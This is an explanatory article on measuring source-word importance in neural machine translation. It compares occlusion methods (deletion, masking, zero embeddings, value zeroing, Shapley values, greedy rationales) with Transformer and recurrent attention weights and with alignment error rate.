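# Comparing occlusion-based word importance with attention weights in neural machine translation

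## The two measures and the translation models they describe

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network, trained on large collections of translated sentences, to translate text from one language into another. Researchers commonly use two methods to find out which words of the original led the network to a particular word of its translation. Occlusion means removing a word from the original and measuring how much the network's prediction changes. The other method is to read the attention weights, which the network already computes at every step and which determine how much each position in the original contributes to the information used to predict the next word.

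Both methods give a score for every pair of a source word (a word of the original sentence) and a target word (a word of the translation). The network computes attention weights as it translates, whereas occlusion requires an extra run of the network per source word, so it would be convenient if the two agreed. Both methods are also used outside translation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists them among the main families of techniques for scoring input words, and notes that researchers have recently adapted them to the kind of large language model used in chatbots.

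### Predicting one word at a time

Most purpose-built translation networks have two halves. An encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one per position, and a decoder produces the translation from those vectors, word by word. If $x$ is the source sentence and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the target words, the probability of the whole translation is a product with one factor per target word:

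$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) gives this factorisation as common to all neural translation models of the time. The words $y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}$ are the target prefix, the part of the translation that already exists when the model predicts word $i$.

One of Stahlberg's examples is the English sentence "history is a great teacher", which comes out in German as "die Geschichte ist ein großer Lehrer". At the sixth step the decoder has the encoder's vectors and the prefix "die Geschichte ist ein großer". It assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary (typically some tens of thousands), and "Lehrer" should get a high one. The chosen word joins the prefix and the process repeats until the model produces an end-of-sentence symbol. (Many systems split rarer words into pieces, so the "word" in these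 formulas may really be a fragment.)

Every prediction therefore has two inputs, the source sentence and the prefix. After "ein großer", German grammar alone nearly guarantees a masculine noun, whatever the English source is. Both measures, as usually applied, score only the words in the source sentence.

### Attention

Early encoder-decoder networks encoded the source sentence as a single fixed-length vector, which made their translations of long sentences worse. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a separate vector for each source position. Their encoder consists of two recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and update a state at each step. One processes the sentence forwards and the other backwards, and concatenating their states at position $j$ gives the vector $h_j$.

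To predict target word $i$, the decoder compares its current state $s_{i-1}$ with every $h_j$ and arrives at a mixture of them:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The function $a$ is a small neural network, trained with the rest of the model, that outputs a raw score $e_{ij}$. The middle formula, the softmax, turns these scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are never negative and sum to one over the source sentence. For a three-word sentence, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts each target word from the weighted sum $c_i$ (the context vector), the decoder's state and the previous target word.

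Because the two recurrent networks together cover the whole sentence, $h_j$ holds information about all of it, with an emphasis on the words near position $j$. An attention weight of 0.67 on position 3 therefore applies to the vector $h_3$, and only indirectly to the third word.

Attention was meant to improve translation. On English to French, with training sentences of up to 50 words, it raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.82 to 26.75. The training did not compare the attention weights with human judgments of which words correspond.

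Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, then introduced the Transformer, which drops the recurrent networks and relies on attention throughout. Its formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$ are queries, those of $K$ are keys and those of $V$ are values. The dot product of a query and a key serves as the score $e_{ij}$, and dividing it by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps the scores from growing too large for training. Cross-attention, the direct successor of the recurrent model's attention, connects the encoder and decoder. Its queries come from the decoder, and its keys and values come from the encoder's output.

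The Transformer computes attention several times for each target word. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head applies its own learned projections to the queries, keys and values before computing its weights. The layer then joins the heads' outputs and passes them through another learned matrix. The base model has six decoder layers with eight heads each, so each target word has 48 sets of cross-attention weights, compared with one in the recurrent model. The Transformer also uses self-attention, which relates positions within one sequence. In each encoder layer, self-attention lets every source vector draw on every other. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) reserve the term "attention weights" for cross-attention, since self-attention does not connect source words with target words.

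### Heat maps and word alignment

A word alignment is a set of links between source and target words that translate each other. The links need not be one to one. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) gives the example of the German "übermorgen", which corresponds to four English words, "the day after tomorrow". The statistical translation systems that preceded neural ones depended on such links, and researchers had built tools such as GIZA++ and fast_align that learn them from large collections of sentence pairs without hand-aligned examples.

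Alignment was already a familiar idea when attention appeared, and attention borrowed its vocabulary. Bahdanau and colleagues named the scoring function $a$ an "alignment model" and suggested reading $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that target word $i$ translates source word $j$. They also printed the weights as heat maps, with source words along one side, target words along the other, and brighter cells for larger weights. The bright cells mostly followed the diagonal, as one expects for English and French, and departed from it correctly where the word order differs. When "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", the largest weight for "zone" was on "Area", and the largest weights for the next two words were on "Economic" and then "European".

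Pictures like that are persuasive, especially because nobody had trained the model to produce them. *A Character-Level Decoder without Explicit Segmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes the mechanism as computing an alignment probability. A year later, in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) called it a commonly held assumption that attention is the same as alignment, and set out to test it.

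Attention weights that are good for translation can be a poor word alignment, as one of the original heat maps shows. When the model translated "the man" as "l' homme", it spread its weight for "l'" over both "the" and "man", whereas a bilingual dictionary would link "l'" only to "the". The weight on "man" is useful because the French article could be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun. Bahdanau and colleagues presented this as a strength of soft weights over hard links, and it probably is one.

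To put a number on the resemblance, researchers convert the weights into links and compare those with links that human annotators have drawn. The usual conversion, which *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) follows, links each target word to the source word with the highest weight. The usual score is the alignment error rate (AER). Annotators mark some links as sure and others, in ambiguous cases, as merely possible, and every sure link also counts as possible. With $A$ for the predicted links, $S$ for the sure ones and $P$ for the possible ones,

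$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

A lower alignment error rate (AER) is better. For example, annotators aligning "the man sleeps" with "l' homme dort" might mark the–l', man–homme and sleeps–dort as sure links and add man–l' as a possible one. If the highest attention weights give man–l', man–homme and sleeps–dort, two of the three predicted links are sure and all three are possible, so AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 3), or about 0.17. If the highest weight for "dort" fell on "the" instead, only one link would be sure and two possible, and AER would rise to 0.5. Ghader and Monz measured an AER of 0.31 for GIZA++ on 508 hand-aligned German-English sentence pairs. Many papers report AER as a percentage.

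AER can give two predictions the same score even when one finds fewer of the sure links. Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, compared two imaginary predictions of 100 links each against 100 sure links. One had 50 links in the possible set and 50 in the sure set; the other had 75 and 25. AER is 0.5 for both, although the second misses three quarters of the sure links. An aligner can exploit this defect by predicting only a few safe links. Fraser and Marcu advised dropping the measure altogether, but researchers in neural translation kept using it. The highest-weight rule prevents this exploit because it always produces one link per target word, but it does so even for target words that correspond to nothing in the source.

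### Occlusion

Occlusion importance is the change in the model's score for a target word when a source word is deleted, masked or replaced. Suppose the model gives "Lehrer" a probability of 0.90 with the full English sentence and 0.15 with "teacher" removed. The importance of "teacher" for "Lehrer" is then 0.75.

The technique came to language from image classification. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, similarly erased words from film reviews to see which ones a sentiment classifier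 depended on. For translation, Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a method used on images into a measure they called prediction difference.

### Whose translation: forced and free decoding

Both measures require a translation, obtained in one of two ways. In forced decoding, the researcher feeds the model a fixed translation, usually a human one, and records the probability of each word given the words before it. In free decoding, the model produces its own translation.

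Human alignments exist for particular sentence pairs, so scoring against them normally requires forced decoding. Ding and colleagues point out that this may make the model continue with a word to which it gives very little probability, and that the links for such a word may be noise. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that AER generally fell as the model's probability for the target word rose. Free decoding avoids the problem, but the resulting translations have no existing human alignments to compare with. Ding and colleagues instead used the output of automatic aligners as the reference, counting a link as sure when the aligner found it in both translation directions. Li and colleagues had people align 200 of their model's own translations by hand, which gives a better reference but does not scale.

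Occlusion requires a kind of forced decoding even when the model produced the translation itself. If the model translated freely with a source word removed, it might produce a quite different sentence, with no counterpart to the target word being compared. The prediction difference therefore uses the same target prefix with and without the source word.

### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The two are easy to confuse, and the paper illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

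They also argue that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human-made correct answers, because both bring in ideas about what the model should have done. By that standard, AER measures plausibility. Human alignments record how a bilingual person connects the words, and a model that mistranslates may well have relied on the wrong ones. Li and colleagues show a Chinese sentence for which the model preferred "construction" to the word in the reference translation, and the prediction difference linked the reference word to the wrong source word. AER counts that link as an error, though it may correctly show what went wrong.

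Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which inputs matter. One way to test its faithfulness is to erase the supposedly important inputs and see whether the model's decision changes. Occlusion has an advantage on this test because it is almost the same procedure, but that doesn't make it an accurate account of the model. All heat maps assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify in the literature but do not endorse. They also prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, since any explanation simpler than the model will fail in some cases.

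### When the two should match

Attention weights are part of the model's internal computation, while occlusion measures how hiding an input word changes the output. Ding and colleagues point out that if two translations of a sentence share a prefix and then diverge, one continuing with a word for "history" and the other with a word for "teacher", the attention weights at that step are identical, because the model computes them before it produces the output word. Occlusion gives each candidate word its own scores. Zeiler and Fergus found a similar difference in an image classifier. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in an upper layer of the network was the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

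The relation between the two measures is more exact in a toy model where each $h_j$ carries information about word $j$ only and the score of a target word is a linear function of the context vector, $w \cdot c_i$. The score is then the sum of the terms $\alpha_{ij}\,(w \cdot h_j)$, and blanking out word $j$ lowers it by exactly that word's term if the other weights stay the same. The attention weight is only one factor in this effect, so the two measures are sure to rank the source words alike only if $w \cdot h_j$ is about the same for all of them. In a real model, the vectors also carry information about neighbouring words, the prefix affects the score, and removing a word changes the remaining weights. This leaves open when a large attention weight should go with a large effect on the output, and what to conclude about the model when it doesn't.

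## How to measure importance by removing source words

To measure occlusion importance, a researcher starts with a source sentence and a translation of it, runs the pair through the model by forced decoding, and records the probability of every target word. The next step is to hide one source word, run the same translation through the model again, and subtract the new probabilities from the old ones. Repeating this for each source word fills a matrix with a row for every source word and a column for every target word. The entry for source word $j$ and target word $i$ is

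$$R_{ij} = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{\setminus j})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the target prefix and $x_{\setminus j}$ is the source sentence without word $j$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the words of "l' homme dort" these probabilities:

| Source sentence | l' | homme | dort |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man sleeps | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| ___ man sleeps | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
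| the ___ sleeps | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| the man ___ | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

Subtracting each lower row from the top one gives "man" an importance of 0.50 for "l'", 0.85 for "homme" and 0.15 for "dort". For "l'", "man" matters more than "the" (0.30), as one would expect, since the form of a French article depends on its noun.

A source sentence of $m$ words takes $m + 1$ passes, because a single pass gives the probabilities of all the target words.

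Unlike attention weights, the entries for a target word do not sum to one, and some can be negative. In the table, the importance of "the" for "homme" is −0.01 because hiding "the" slightly raises the probability of "homme". A negative value means that the hidden part was evidence against the output, as Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) explain for images in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*. Hiding a source word cannot lower a probability by more than its starting value, so if the model gives a target word 0.05 to begin with, every importance in that column is at most 0.05. An almost blank column in a heat map may therefore only mean that the model would have chosen a different word.

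Researchers can use *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a software toolkit that computes source-by-target matrices by occlusion, attention and several other methods, instead of writing the procedure themselves. Its occlusion code returns absolute values, so a word whose removal raises a probability by 0.2 gets the same score as one whose removal lowers it by 0.2.

### What to put in the gap

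The most obvious way to remove a source word is to delete it. Deleting "great" from "history is a great teacher" leaves a grammatical sentence, but deleting "teacher" does not. Deletion also moves every later word one place to the left. A Transformer keeps track of word order by adding a position vector to each word's vector, so deleting "history" changes the input for all four remaining words. Some of the measured effect may come from this shift.

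Replacing a source word with a placeholder symbol keeps the other words in their positions. BERT, a Transformer trained to fill in blanks in text, has a mask symbol that occurs constantly in its training data. Many translation models have only a symbol for unknown words. If the model splits rare words into pieces, that symbol rarely appears in training, because the pieces can spell almost anything. The Inseq toolkit still uses the unknown-word symbol by default for occlusion. In reply to the user JanAthmer, a maintainer suggested editing the code to use zeros instead.

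An embedding is the vector that represents a word when it enters the model. Setting a source word's embedding to all zeros removes the word's content but leaves its position vector in place.

The remaining option is to substitute other words at random and average the results, which is how prediction difference began. Zintgraf and colleagues built on a method that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008, with three ways to make an input feature unknown to a classifier. One can mark it as unknown (few classifiers allow this), retrain the classifier without it (hopeless for a large network), or average the prediction over the values the feature might have had. Li and colleagues applied the averaging to translation:

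$$P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{\setminus j}) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid x_{\setminus j})\, P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{j \to w}) \approx \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P(w)}\big[P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{j \to w})\big]$$

Here $x_{j \to w}$ is the source sentence with $w$ in place of word $j$. The exact sum weights each candidate $w$ by its probability in that context. The approximation on the right replaces this probability with the word's overall frequency in the training data, and uses a few random draws instead of the full vocabulary of up to 30,000 words. Some of the resulting sentences are strange because the draws ignore context. The most frequent words are function words, so a typical draw might turn the example into "history is a great of".

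Zintgraf and colleagues considered the same shortcut very crude for images. They sampled replacement pixels that fitted the surrounding ones, and their heat maps concentrated more on the object in the picture. Under this scheme, a feature scores highly only if it affects the prediction and is hard to guess from its surroundings. For text, the second condition could be a problem. After "the United States of", a language model supplies "America" with near certainty, so averaging over its suggestions barely changes the prediction. "America" then gets an importance near zero for the output word "Amerika", even if the translation model depends on it. This could affect any method that uses language-model replacements, including the one Inseq offers.

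Li and colleagues also proposed a cheaper version that replaces all the sampling with one zero embedding:

$$R_{ij} = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{j \to \mathbf{0}})$$

They compared the two on a six-layer Transformer translating Chinese into English, linking each target word to its most important source word and scoring the links against human alignments:

| Replacement | AER (%) |
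|---|---|
| 1 sampled word | 44.92 |
| 2 sampled words | 43.30 |
| 4 sampled words | 42.42 |
| 20 sampled words | 41.83 |
| 50 sampled words | 41.73 |
| Zero embedding | 41.77 |

The zero embedding does as well as fifty samples with about a fiftieth of the computation. A 25-word sentence takes 26 passes instead of 1,251. But AER depends only on the top-ranked source word for each target word, so two methods with equal AER could still give different scores and rank the other source words differently.

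Li and colleagues suggest that the good result comes from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. In their view, a zero embedding at test time recreates conditions from training. This is probably part of the explanation, but standard dropout zeroes numbers individually and almost never zeroes all of the several hundred numbers in a vector at once.

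### Sentences unlike the training data

Training on complete sentences does not teach a model to make sensible predictions when words are missing. When occluding a source word lowers the probability of a target word, the cause may be the missing information or the model's poor handling of an unfamiliar kind of input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured how much the choice of replacement for removed words matters. They trained classifiers based on BERT and its close relative RoBERTa to judge either whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is positive. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random and recorded the accuracy with each of five replacements. The same words were missing each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the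 replacement.

The mask symbol and an attention mask, which makes the model ignore the removed positions, did best. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask symbol. This counts somewhat against Li and colleagues' explanation, because BERT's standard training includes dropout. Words sampled from a language model often scored more than 10 points below the best method. This gap is hard to interpret because a fluent replacement can change what a review says (a "moving" film becomes a "dull" one), and the classifier should then change its answer.

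Hase and colleagues accept that these scores correctly measure how the model's prediction changes when a word is removed. They object because people take the scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. For example, if a sentiment classifier is trained only on single words, masking the word always leaves a lone mask symbol, which never occurred in training. The prediction for that input depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting values, and every importance score is a difference from that arbitrary number.

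Their remedy is to add copies of the training examples with most of the words removed, so that models get used to gaps. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between replacements. It also changed the measured importance of words. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, they used random search to find the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing these words lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in models trained with gaps. A good part of the original effect seems to have occurred because the input was unfamiliar to the models.

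The replacements might rank differently for translation models, particularly those trained without a mask symbol. If the model can't be retrained, an easy precaution is to compute the matrix with two different replacements and check whether the same source words score highest.

### Where to make the cut

Researchers can remove a source word at the embedding, in the encoder or in cross-attention, but removing it later eliminates less of its information. Deleting the word or zeroing its embedding keeps it out of the computation entirely. Blocking its position in cross-attention removes one encoder vector, but the decoder can still use information about the word contained in the other vectors.

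Removing an encoder vector from cross-attention tests the vector that the attention weight refers to. People usually want to know about the word itself, and removing the word from the input tests that. If the result of removing the word disagrees with the attention weight, one possible reason is that the encoder mixes information from different words into each vector.

There are two ways to block a position inside attention. In the three-word sentence from the previous section, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention mask excludes the first position before the softmax, so the other two weights grow to 0.73 and 0.27 to sum to one. Setting the first position's value vector to zero instead leaves all three weights unchanged, but that position contributes nothing to the mixture. The effect measured by masking therefore includes the increased weight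 on the remaining words.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced the second approach as value zeroing. To find how much word $j$ contributes to the vector at position $i$, one sets the value vectors of word $j$ to zero in all the heads of a layer, recomputes the layer's output at position $i$, and takes the cosine distance from the original output:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

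The distance is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. The score uses the output of the whole layer, so it reflects everything the layer does after attention.

The argument for leaving the queries and keys unchanged is that removing a word from the input alters them, and therefore the attention weights, so the comparison is between two different attention patterns. This is a good argument if the aim is to learn how a layer combines its inputs. But when measuring how much the translation depends on a word, any shift in attention caused by removing it is legitimately part of the word's effect.

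Value zeroing also stops at the layer's output and does not use the probability of the target word, so at a given step it gives the same scores whichever word comes next. In this it resembles attention more than occlusion. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compares it with ordinary occlusion, using BERT and sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of a blank. In "the pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", for instance, "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". The rank correlation between value zeroing and the drop in probability after replacing a word with the unknown symbol was 0.26, and 0.31 after training BERT further on the task. These were the highest correlations of any method compared (raw attention had −0.10 and −0.07), but they are too low for value zeroing to serve as a quick substitute for occlusion.

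Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, extended value zeroing to encoder-decoder models, including their cross-attention. Its main advantage in translation is speed. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted importance matrices for 220,000 sentence pairs in each of three language pairs. They judged many removal-based methods too slow for this, so they used value zeroing, averaged over layers, to represent the family.

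### Probability or log-probability

The formula for $R_{ij}$ subtracts probabilities, but one can also subtract their logarithms, or the logarithms of the odds $p/(1-p)$. Zintgraf and colleagues chose log-odds. The choice has a large effect on which changes look big, as two examples show (with natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat):

| Change in probability | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | Drop in log-odds |
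|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| 0.003 to 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The first change is 150 times as large as the second in probability, but less than half as large in log-probability. A change in log-probability depends on the ratio of the probabilities before and after, and the second change cuts the probability to a third of its original value, while the first cuts it only to two thirds. In log-odds the first change is larger again, because log-odds stretch the scale near one as well as near zero.

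Within one target word's column, all three scales rank the source words identically, because they start from the same original probability and score a source word higher the lower the probability falls without it. (With sampled replacements, this requires averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm.) Any comparison with attention that uses only rankings within a target word therefore gives the same result on all three scales.

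The scale matters when one averages over target words or correlates the actual values. With forced decoding, the least probable words of a human translation can dominate an average of log-probability drops, but they barely affect an average of probability drops. However, summing the log-probability drops over all the target words gives the drop in the log-probability of the whole translation, so log-probabilities are the natural choice for measuring a source word's effect on the entire sentence.

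On all three scales, a drop for "Lehrer" is ambiguous. Probabilities sum to one over the vocabulary, so "Lehrer" can lose probability because the evidence for it has weakened or because the evidence for "Dozent" has grown. Zintgraf and colleagues give a clear example from image classification, a photograph of an elephant for which the classifier's top three answers were different kinds of elephant. The raw scores for all three, before the softmax, depended on much the same parts of the picture, but after the softmax the ears distinguished one kind from another.

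To study why a model chose one word over another, one can measure how removing each source word changes the difference between their probabilities. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a model translated "the teacher loses her job" into Dutch with "zijn" ("his") instead of "haar" ("her"). Plain occlusion would identify the source words that supported "zijn", including any that supported both pronouns equally. Occlusion applied to the difference between the two probabilities would identify the words that led the model to prefer "zijn" to "haar".

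### Keeping the translation fixed

Holding the target prefix fixed makes the two passes comparable, but the prefix may already contain the information that the occlusion was supposed to remove.

The speech models studied by Mohebbi and colleagues illustrate this. In the French sentence "elle a perdu les livres" ("she lost the books"), the plural "livres" sounds exactly like the singular "livre", so a system that transcribes speech has to infer the plural from "les". In models with an encoder and a decoder, the sound of "les" contributed little at that point. The models relied instead on the written "les", which was already in the prefix. If a researcher silenced "les" in the recording but kept the prefix, the probability of "livres" would probably hardly change, even though the model might never have written "les" without that sound. Occlusion with a fixed prefix measures what a source word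 adds at one step, given everything already written. The word's influence on earlier steps appears only in the columns for those steps.

The alternative is to let the model translate afresh every time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, do this with many altered sentences at once. They use a second network, a variational autoencoder, which turns a sentence into a vector and back again; adding a little noise to the vector produces sentences of similar meaning with some words changed. The translation system translates all of them. For each word $y_i$ of the original translation, the researchers then fit a logistic regression that predicts whether $y_i$ appears in a new translation $\tilde{y}$ from which of the original source words are present in the altered sentence $\tilde{x}$:

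$$P(y_i \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sigma\big(\theta_i^\top \phi(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The vector $\phi(\tilde{x})$ has a one for each original source word still present and a zero for each missing one, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability. The fitted weights $\theta_i$ are the importance scores, and the method also estimates how uncertain they are.

The altered sentences in this design are more natural than sentences with holes, and the method does not need any probabilities from the translation system. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied it to a commercial system from Microsoft and even to a human translator. But it is less precise in other ways, because it counts a word as absent when the translation uses a synonym and as present when the word turns up in a completely different role. It also fits a separate regression for each target word, from a whole batch of new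 translations. A more basic difficulty for comparison with attention is that each set of attention weights belongs to one step in one translation, so a score that pools many different translations has no single set of weights to go with it.

### Pieces of words

Most current models process pieces of words, while alignments and readers use whole words. Suppose a model splits "teacher" into "teach" and "er". Occluding only "er" may have little effect, because "teach" makes it easy to guess. Adding up the effects of the separate pieces can therefore badly understate the importance of the word. Occluding all the pieces together is better, and it also saves time because the number of passes then depends on the number of words. Mohebbi and colleagues did the equivalent for speech, zeroing all the slices of audio that belonged to a word (19 on average).

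The probability of a target word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Suppose "Lehrer" consists of "Lehr" and "er", and hiding "teacher" lowers the probability of "Lehr" from 0.90 to 0.20 but that of "er" only from 0.98 to 0.97, because "Lehr" is still in the prefix. The probability of the whole word falls from 0.88 to 0.19, which gives an importance of 0.69. Averaging the drops for the two pieces gives about 0.36, only half as much, because the probability of the second piece barely changes.

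Toolkits often score each subword separately and then merge the scores. For example, Inseq can combine the scores of "Expl" and "anation" into one score for "Explanation". This is harmless for attention, where the shares of the pieces add up, but merging occlusion scores is not equivalent to removing the whole word.

### Words that back each other up

The French sentence "il ne dort pas" ("he does not sleep") translates into German as "er schläft nicht". Two French words, "ne" and "pas", mark the negation. Suppose the model gives "nicht" a probability of 0.90 with both words present, 0.88 with either one removed and 0.10 with both removed. Removing one word at a time gives each an importance of only 0.02, even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.80.

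Shapley values, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, divide that 0.80 between the two words. They average a word's effect over all the orders in which one could remove the words. If "ne" goes first, its removal costs 0.02 and the removal of "pas" then costs 0.78. In the opposite order the numbers swap. Each word gets the average of 0.02 and 0.78, which is 0.40. In general, if $v(S)$ is the probability of the target word when only the source words in the set $S$ are present, the Shapley value of word $j$ in a sentence of $m$ words is

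$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The values of all the words add up to the total difference between the full sentence and an empty one.

Single removals can also overstate importance, for example with an idiom that may need all its words. Suppose the right translation has a probability of 0.90 when two words are both present and 0.10 if either or both are missing. Removing either word alone lowers the probability by 0.80, so the two effects sum to 1.60, twice the effect of removing both. The Shapley values are again 0.40 each. Shapley values therefore divide the credit fairly but do not distinguish words that can replace each other from words that depend on each other. Comparing the effects of single and joint removal can separate the two cases.

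In this example, single-word occlusion understates the importance of "pas" by giving it 0.02. If the model puts a large attention weight on "pas", comparing the two may wrongly suggest that the attention is misleading.

Testing groups of words takes a lot of computation. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and about a million subsets, so exact Shapley values are impractical to compute and have to be estimated from a random sample of orders. Many of the subsets also lack at least half the words, which makes the problem of unfamiliar input much worse. For images, Zintgraf and colleagues removed square patches of neighbouring pixels because they expected removing a single pixel to have no effect. To their surprise, it did have one, but the resulting maps were hard to interpret. In text, one can similarly remove several adjacent words together, which is a sensible way to treat names and idioms.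 A two-word window would still miss "ne" and "pas", which have a verb between them.

### Greedy rationales

Instead of removing words from a full sentence, one can start with almost nothing and add words until the prediction comes back. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, define the best rationale for a target word as the smallest set of words from which the model would still make the same prediction. In translation, the set can contain source words $S_x$ and words of the target prefix $S_y$:

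$$\min_{S_x, S_y}\; |S_x| + |S_y| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{y'} P(y' \mid x_{S_x}, y_{S_y}) = y_i$$

Finding the smallest set exactly would require trying an enormous number of combinations, so the method uses a greedy approximation. It starts with only the most recent target word, because a Transformer makes its prediction from that position. It then tries each remaining word, keeps the one that raises the probability of $y_i$ the most, and repeats until $y_i$ is the model's most likely next word. In the negation example, if adding "pas" alone is enough to make "nicht" the top prediction, the procedure stops there. The rationale then includes "pas" but omits the other negation word. It therefore captures the negation, which single removal misses, but a word's absence from the rationale doesn't prove that the word is irrelevant.

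Finding a rationale takes more model runs than plain occlusion. With 20 source words and 10 words of prefix, adding one word to the set takes close to 30 runs, and every target word needs its own search. The runs are short, however, because the model processes only the few words in the set.

All of this requires a model to make sensible predictions from only a few words, which ordinary training does not prepare it to do. Vafa and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 the single word "the" at various positions other than the start of a text, and its top prediction for the next word was another "the". In a cleaner test, they trained small models on strings of 17 random binary digits followed by an equals sign and whichever digit was in the majority. Given only a few of the digits, a model should be unsure of the answer. The model with ordinary training was far too confident, though it did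 as well as its counterpart on complete strings.

The counterpart was trained with word dropout, which hides whole words at random, and the same technique can teach an existing model to handle missing words. Vafa and colleagues continued training a standard Transformer for German-English translation. They gave it the full input half the time, and otherwise hid each word with probability $1 - 1/T$, where $T$ is the sentence length, which leaves about one word on average. After 410,000 steps of this training, the model's BLEU score was still 34.8.

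To test the rationales, the researchers joined unrelated pairs of sentences and their translations end to end. A rationale for a word in one translation should contain nothing from the other pair. Greedy rationales included an average of 0.12 source words from the wrong sentence. The researchers also built rationales by adding words in order of their attention weight, averaged over all layers and heads, until the model made its original prediction again. These included an average of 0.58 source words from the wrong sentence. The share of rationales with at least one such mistake was nearly the same, at 9 per cent for the greedy method and 8 per cent for attention, so attention-based rationales seem to include many more irrelevant words when they go wrong.

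On 500 hand-aligned German-English sentence pairs, greedy rationales contained 4.9 words on average, compared with 10.7 for attention-based rationales, and matched the human alignments better overall. But the first source word each method chose was in the human alignment about equally often, 64 per cent of the time for the greedy method and 66 per cent for attention.

The extra training produces a new model, which may rely on different source words from the original even if its BLEU score is unchanged. A comparison of rationales with attention should therefore take both from the retrained model, and the results apply to the original only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

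## How to extract attention weights that can be compared

A recurrent model's attention weights already form a matrix of the same shape as the occlusion matrix, whereas the base Transformer produces 48 such matrices for the same translation. The usual way to get a single matrix is to average some or all of them:

$$\bar{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{(\ell,h) \in \mathcal{S}} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

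Here $\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$ is the weight on source position $j$ for target word $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of heads to include. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, use this formula for models that transcribe or translate speech. The set can contain all 48 heads, the eight heads of one layer, or a single head. In every case, the averaged weights sum to one over the source positions.

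### Layers

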